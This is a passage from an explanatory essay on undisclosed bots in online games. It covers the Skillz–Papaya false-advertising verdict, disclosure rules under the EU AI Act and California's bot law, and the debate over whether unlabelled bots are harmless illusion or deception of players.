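Papaya advertised its games as fair and based on skill. Kelley Drye's *Game Company Hit with $420+ Million False Advertising Verdict* reports that when players posted suspicions about bots online, many of Papaya's replies neither confirmed nor denied them. The ruling found that Papaya, on instructions from its executives, denied using bots when players complained. Papaya stopped using bots in late 2023.

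Skillz sued Papaya for false advertising in 2024. A jury awarded Skillz $420 million in April 2026, and in July the judge instead ordered Papaya to hand over $719 million in profits, plus about $10 million in legal fees. She refused to ban Papaya from using bots, because the wrong was the false advertising, not the bots. But she found that Papaya could not have entered the market as it did while describing its bots truthfully, because payment companies would not have worked with it and customers would not have wanted to compete against bots.

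The judge also refused to make Papaya notify its users of its past use of bots, because more than two years had passed and it was unclear how many current users had seen the false advertising. Regulatory Oversight's *When Skill-Based Isn't* (2026) advises other operators that simulating competition with undisclosed bots exposes them to claims of false advertising and fraud, even if the bots serve a practical purpose.

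Skillz had made similar allegations about bots against another rival, AviaGames. But the judgment it won in that case, for about $42 million, was for copying its intellectual property, so it is weaker evidence on whether companies must disclose bots. The companies later settled for $80 million, according to GamesBeat's *Skillz wins $420M judgment in lawsuit against Papaya alleging bot fraud*.

Skillz is still trying to collect from Papaya, which has appealed in the United States and begun insolvency proceedings in Israel. In August 2026 an Israeli court temporarily halted collection, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Papaya Gaming wins temporary stay after $719 million US judgment*. In October a US bankruptcy court restricted payments from Papaya's American accounts. The court found that Papaya had moved more than $70 million to Israel in the months before the trial, according to Mobilegamer.biz's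 *US court blocks Papaya from moving money out of the US* (2026).

On 17 November the Tel Aviv District Court considered Papaya's revised plan for repaying its debts. Nitzan Shafir (2026) reported in the Israeli newspaper *Globes* that the judge stressed the importance of keeping the company running and told Skillz, which opposes the plan, to propose a concrete alternative.

### What disclosure laws require

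The Papaya case depended on what the company had told its customers. Some laws require disclosure of certain automated systems even when there has been no false advertising.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems intended to interact directly with people. Providers must design them so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction.

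The article does not mention game opponents, but its general wording could cover some of them. A labelled practice bot would be easy to justify, as would a dragon in a single-player game, since players don't expect it to be a person. An unlabelled bot in an online match is harder to justify, because the more it resembles a person, the less the studio can argue that it is obviously a bot. Identifying bots only in match records would be too late to satisfy the timing rule, but a notice before the match that some opponents are bots might be enough. A studio could also argue that exchanging gunfire is not the kind of direct interaction the article covers.

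Whether the Act covers a bot also depends on how the bot works. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce outputs, and its introductory text excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. A bot trained on human play is therefore more likely to be covered than one that follows a hand-written behaviour tree, even if players find them equally convincing. A system like Papaya's might also fall outside the definition if it assigned scores by fixed rules.

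California's bot law, which took effect in 2019, applies to automated accounts on large online platforms. It prohibits using one to mislead people in California about its artificial identity, but only when the person using it intends to deceive someone about the content of a communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. Someone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

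An unlabelled opponent in a free match would probably fall outside this law, because the studio is not using it to sell anything at that moment. The law more plausibly applies when a fake competitor encourages someone to pay an entry fee, but a court would still have to decide whether a username and a score count as a communication with deceptive content. Skillz did not need to settle that question because it relied on federal and New York law against false or deceptive advertising.

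### Game illusion or deception

Games routinely hide how they work. A designer may make enemies miss their first shots or wait their turn to attack, and players might enjoy the fight less if they saw every such adjustment. On this view, an unlabelled bot is part of the illusion, does players no harm, and gives beginners opponents they can beat. Yang suggests that a label could spoil this benefit. When a bot replaces someone who has disconnected, a label could also interrupt the match for little gain, since the players in *Korona:Nemesis* could not tell the learned replacements from the people they copied.

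The objection is that players take a list of opponents as information about the real world. They know that a dragon is part of the fiction, but they may have chosen an online match for the chance to meet other people. Giving a bot an ordinary username encourages them to believe it is a person, which is the kind of deception Milani and colleagues wanted to avoid.

The objection is much stronger when money is involved, because players need to know whom they are competing against to decide whether an entry fee is worth paying. Beating weak bots can also inflate a player's rank. The game may then match that player with opponents who are too strong, or give teammates a partner who is weaker than the rank suggests. Telling the player about the bots would not solve this, because the rank would still mislead other people who rely on it. *PUBG* avoided the problem by keeping bots out of ranked play.

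Pride is harder to assess. If Yang and colleagues are right about why people played more, the bots worked partly because players drew conclusions about their own skill that they might not have drawn if they had known their opponents were bots. Those conclusions could still be correct if practice against bots improved their play. A studio could test whether novices who had played against bots went on to do better against people than similar novices who had not. If they did no better, the bots would have increased their confidence without improving their play, and the studio would have a weaker case for hiding which opponents were bots.
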